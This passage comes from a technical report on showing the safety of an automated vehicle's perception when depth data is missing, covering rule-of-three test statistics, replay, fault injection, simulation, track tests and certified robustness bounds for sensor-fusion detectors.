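The share of hours spent in each mode can change without any change to the vehicle. If a dusty route raises the time without depth from 1 to 10 percent of hours, the total rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and the vehicle misses its target. At these rates, the vehicle can operate without depth for at most about 9 percent of hours and still meet the target.

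### The rule of three

A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a disaster can't conclude that the risk is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule for this case. If no event has occurred in *n* patients and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk is 3/*n*, which is 3 percent for the surgeon.

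The same rule works for hours of driving. If misses occur independently at a constant rate *r*, the probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. A vehicle with a rate above 3/*n* would therefore have more than a 95 percent chance of at least one miss in *n* hours.

To show a rate of 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses per hour in each mode, the maker needs 3 million hours without a dangerous miss in each. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day collects the hours with depth in about ten months. The vehicles are without depth only 1 percent of the time, so the fleet has to drive 300 million hours to collect 3 million without it, which takes 82 years. Collecting enough hours for the silent losses in the table takes over 800 years.

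Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimate in *Driving to Safety* that showing an automated vehicle's reliability in terms of deaths and injuries takes hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. They conclude that test driving alone can't provide sufficient evidence. An optional input requires even more driving, since the maker has to divide the hours required in a mode by the share of time the vehicle spends in it to get the total.

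A good vehicle can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true miss rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times better than required, it still has a 26 percent chance of at least one miss in 3 million hours. After one miss, the maker needs 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim, and after two, 6.3 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes upper limits for zero to ten fatal crashes, and criticises earlier mileage estimates for using a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for such small numbers.

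The maker could instead give the camera-only mode a share of the total risk. If the mode may contribute half of the target, or 5 × 10⁻⁷, and accounts for 1 percent of driving hours, its own rate may be as high as 5 × 10⁻⁵. Demonstrating that rate takes only 60,000 hours without depth, which the fleet collects in 6 million hours of ordinary driving. But the mode could then be fifty times worse than the target, which is also the weakness of certifying the average. A looser limit for a rare mode is easier to defend if the mode lasts only until the end of the trip.

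*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three limits accumulates the pessimism in each one. Suppose a vehicle spends a tenth of its time in each of ten modes and drives 3 million hours in each without a miss. The weighted sum of the ten limits is 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, but the 30 million hours together support a limit of 10⁻⁷. The maker can use the separate limits to judge each mode, and the pooled hours to limit the total rate if those hours match the mix of modes in use.

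### Removing depth from recorded drives

Because depth is optional, if the fleet records its camera and depth data, the maker can replay the recordings with the filler in place of the depth input. The same 3 million hours then provide test evidence for both modes, and the maker can replay them after each retraining. The recorded depth data also helps to find people the cameras missed, though not people both sensors missed.

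Published perception tests can be used to compare networks, but they are far too small to support a dangerous-miss rate anywhere near 10⁻⁶ per hour. The nuScenes collection contains 5.6 hours of driving, so even if a detector made no dangerous misses in all of it, the upper limit on its rate would be about one every two hours.

Average accuracy can also hide the failures that matter most for safety. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports an mAP of 68.3 for its detector without the front camera image and 65.9 with only the front image. Losing five cameras instead of one lowers mAP by only 2.4 points because the detector relies mostly on lidar. Neither figure separately measures detection of people directly ahead, where a missing front camera would do the most harm. Average accuracy can't support the conclusion by Narayanan and colleagues that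 their detector keeps "essential safety margins" when it loses a sensor.

A replay can also be too easy. Burton points out that a measured failure rate is a good substitute for the real one only if the test inputs have the same distribution as those in use. If the maker removes depth from all recordings alike, most of them will be from clear days, whereas real losses cluster in spray, when the cameras also work badly. Suppose the cameras alone miss people at 10⁻⁶ per hour in dry weather and 10⁻⁴ in spray. Suppose also that spray makes up 1 percent of driving but half of the hours without lidar. The replay would give a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, while the real rate would be about 5 × 10⁻⁵, 25 times higher. The maker can correct for this by weighting the recordings by the conditions in which real losses occur, but it needs to know those conditions and have enough recordings of them.

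Degraded and wrong data are harder to replay than absent data, because the maker has to choose which faults to simulate. Zhao and colleagues observe that many robust fusion methods focus on predefined corruptions. A network that passes a replay of the faults it was trained on may still fail on others.

### Counting encounters at short range

In most hours of driving, no missed detection could hurt anyone. Suppose a person comes within the delivery vehicle's stopping distance once every 100 hours. A target of 10⁻⁶ misses per hour then allows one miss in 10,000 such encounters, and by the rule of three the maker needs 30,000 encounters instead of 3 million hours without a miss. The maker can collect these encounters much faster on busy streets. If people step out twice as often as assumed, the vehicle can miss only one in 20,000 encounters.

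The requirement can then cover only dangerous errors. In Salay and colleagues' method, developers work out which patterns of misses are dangerous, such as missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30 percent of the frames. In their example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle, the worst case is a braking interruption that begins 19.65 metres away. Their test counts only misses of the vehicle directly ahead, so missing a parked car down a side street doesn't affect the result.

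Speed also affects how many frames the detector may miss. Using only its cameras in daylight, the delivery vehicle detects people at 15 metres and needs all 15 to stop from 36 km/h. At 28 km/h it stops in about 10 metres, which leaves 5 metres, or roughly six more frames at ten frames per second. The extra frames help a lot with random misses, but they don't help if the person is invisible to the cameras throughout.

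Test data should go to the conditions with the least evidence. Salay and colleagues measured a miss rate of 4.5 percent on crowded frames, but they had so few of these frames that they had to assume 11 percent to allow for sampling error. If they had measured the same 4.5 percent on 1,479 crowded frames, as many as they had of ordinary ones, the calculated limit on dangerous sequences of misses would have been less than an eighth as high, with no change to the detector.

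### Fault injection, simulation and track tests

A replay without depth starts with the depth data already missing, so it doesn't test whether the vehicle detects the loss. Engineers test detection by fault injection, which means causing faults in a running system, for example by unplugging the lidar, freezing its frames or smearing mud on its window. Stelzer and colleagues did this on a small scale with one of their three depth sensors.

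Fault injection needs little test time because the maker counts losses instead of hours. If the monitor detects 300 injected losses out of 300, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 percent on the share it misses. In the table above, lowering the silent share from 10 to 1 percent of the hours without depth would cut the total risk from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. But the 300 faults have to resemble the real ones in kind and frequency. Unplugging the same cable 300 times doesn't test whether the monitor detects mud on the sensor. The silent share of losses is also smaller than the silent share of hours if a detected loss lasts until the vehicle reaches the depot and a silent one lasts until the next inspection.

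Simulation can supply millions of encounters, including ones too dangerous to stage, but it is much less certain how well the results apply to real roads. In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained and tested four detectors on scenes from a simulated town, and all four scored 100 percent at detecting cars. On real recordings from KITTI, the same four designs scored from 19 percent (camera only) to 85 percent (camera and lidar fused). A maker who relied on the simulated results alone would conclude that losing the lidar does not affect car detection.

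Simulation is more convincing for showing what happens after the perception system misses an object than for estimating how often it does. Braking, tracking and timing follow known physics and software, so the maker can insert misses into simulated drives and count how many end in a crash, as Salay and colleagues propose. The miss rate should come from real sensor data.

A test track is the best place to measure detection distance through a muddy window, the time the vehicle takes to change mode and its stopping distance on a wet surface, because the sensors, dirt and brakes are all real. The braking tests in FMVSS 127 are track tests, and a maker could repeat them with the radar covered. However, track testing is too slow to produce large samples. A team that stages 100 crossings a day needs 300 days for 30,000, in one mode and one kind of light. It will probably use the same few dummies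 throughout, so the crossings would be far from independent samples of the people on a street.

### Mathematical certificates

A certified robustness bound covers every change to an input within a stated limit, so the maker doesn't have to test a sample of those changes. Researchers have obtained such bounds for fusion networks by feeding the network many altered copies of an input and combining the outputs.

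*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies a network that marks the drivable road using a colour image and a depth image. The method keeps a random 9,000 of the 465,750 colour pixels and 1,000 of the depth pixels, hides the rest and runs the network. It repeats this 100 times and gives each output pixel the label with the most votes. If an attacker or a fault changes only a few pixels, most of the random selections contain none of them, so the vote can't change much.

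Let *p* be the winning label's share of the votes and *p′* the runner-up's, after allowing for sampling error. Let *q* be the probability that a selection contains no changed pixel. Apart from small rounding terms, the label is safe if

p − p′ ≥ 2(1 − q)

The left side can't exceed 1, so *q* must be at least one half. With these settings, this condition allows changes to at most about 320 depth pixels, or 0.07 percent of the image, if the colour image is unchanged. A glass door covering 1 percent of the image would affect over 4,600 depth pixels.

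If depth is missing altogether, every depth pixel has changed and *q* is zero. The condition then requires a lead of 2, which is impossible. The only way to satisfy it is to select no depth pixels, in which case the certified system doesn't use depth.

Within its limits, the method works better than an earlier one designed for single inputs. Wang and colleagues' road test used only 58 images, and they also tested the method on recognising emotions from videos with 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames. When an attacker could alter eight frames of each kind, the method guaranteed correct answers for more than 40 percent of the videos, while the earlier method guaranteed none. Missing data was easier to certify against than false data. With ten altered frames of each kind, the guaranteed share fell to zero, but it stayed above 60 percent when the attacker could only delete ten of each.

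*SAGG* (2026) gives a formula for a simpler kind of network, which processes each modality separately and adds up the results. If only one modality changes, the output is safe if the change is smaller than *m*/(2*L*), where *m* is the winning class's lead and *L* limits how fast the scores can change with that input. Suppose the lead is 2, *L* is 1 per metre, and the depth map has 10,000 pixels with an average distance of 10 metres. The limit is then 1 metre, which covers an error of 1 centimetre in every pixel or 1 metre in a single pixel. Replacing the map with zeros changes it by at least 1,000 metres on the same scale.

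Huang and colleagues certify detection in conditions closer to driving, where the car ahead turns by up to 30 degrees or stands anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away. They add random noise to the camera and lidar data and use the median of the detector's outputs. They also divide the range of angles or distances into steps of 0.1 degrees or 1 centimetre, calculate a limit for each step and use the worst. The table gives the share of 62 simulated scenes in which the detector is guaranteed to report the car with at least 80 percent confidence, and the share in which its box is guaranteed to overlap the true one by at least half. These guarantees hold with 95 percent confidence because the method estimates the median from samples.

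| Detector | Inputs | Car turned up to 30°: detected / box correct | Car 10–15 m away: detected / box correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% / 0% | 27% / 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% / 53% | 61% / 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The table only partly supports Huang and colleagues' conclusion that fusion makes detectors more robust. The camera-only detector has a better guarantee of reporting a turned car than CLOCs does, and FocalsConv goes from the best guarantee to none when the car's distance varies instead of its angle. A certificate for one kind of change therefore does not reliably predict robustness to another.

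Neither method's results cover fog, rain or dirt. Huang and colleagues write that theirs extends to any change that can be described by a fixed formula with measurable parameters. A maker could use a formula for fog, but the guarantee would not necessarily hold for real fog. The maker could also define a gradual fade from full depth data to none. The certified result is the worst along that range, so it could be no better than the detector's result without depth data.

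The maker doesn't need a proof of how the network behaves when the depth map is absent. For a given camera image, the network then receives one known filler input, so the maker can run it and check the result. Proofs are more useful for small errors in a depth map, because there are too many possible errors to test.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer certificate that covers simultaneous changes to an image and a text, and tests it on filters for harmful content. A depth map in which each pixel is either valid or missing similarly mixes continuous and discrete data, but the results may not carry over to vehicles.

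Some papers claim a guarantee for missing inputs. *Compass* (2026), on finding cracks in images from several sensors, trains its network on an equal mix of examples with the available inputs and examples with one more input removed, and presents this as a theoretical guarantee of robustness. The argument only limits average error. Since errors can't be negative, the average error with one more input missing is at most twice the average over the mix, but single images or rare combinations of sensors can still have much larger errors.
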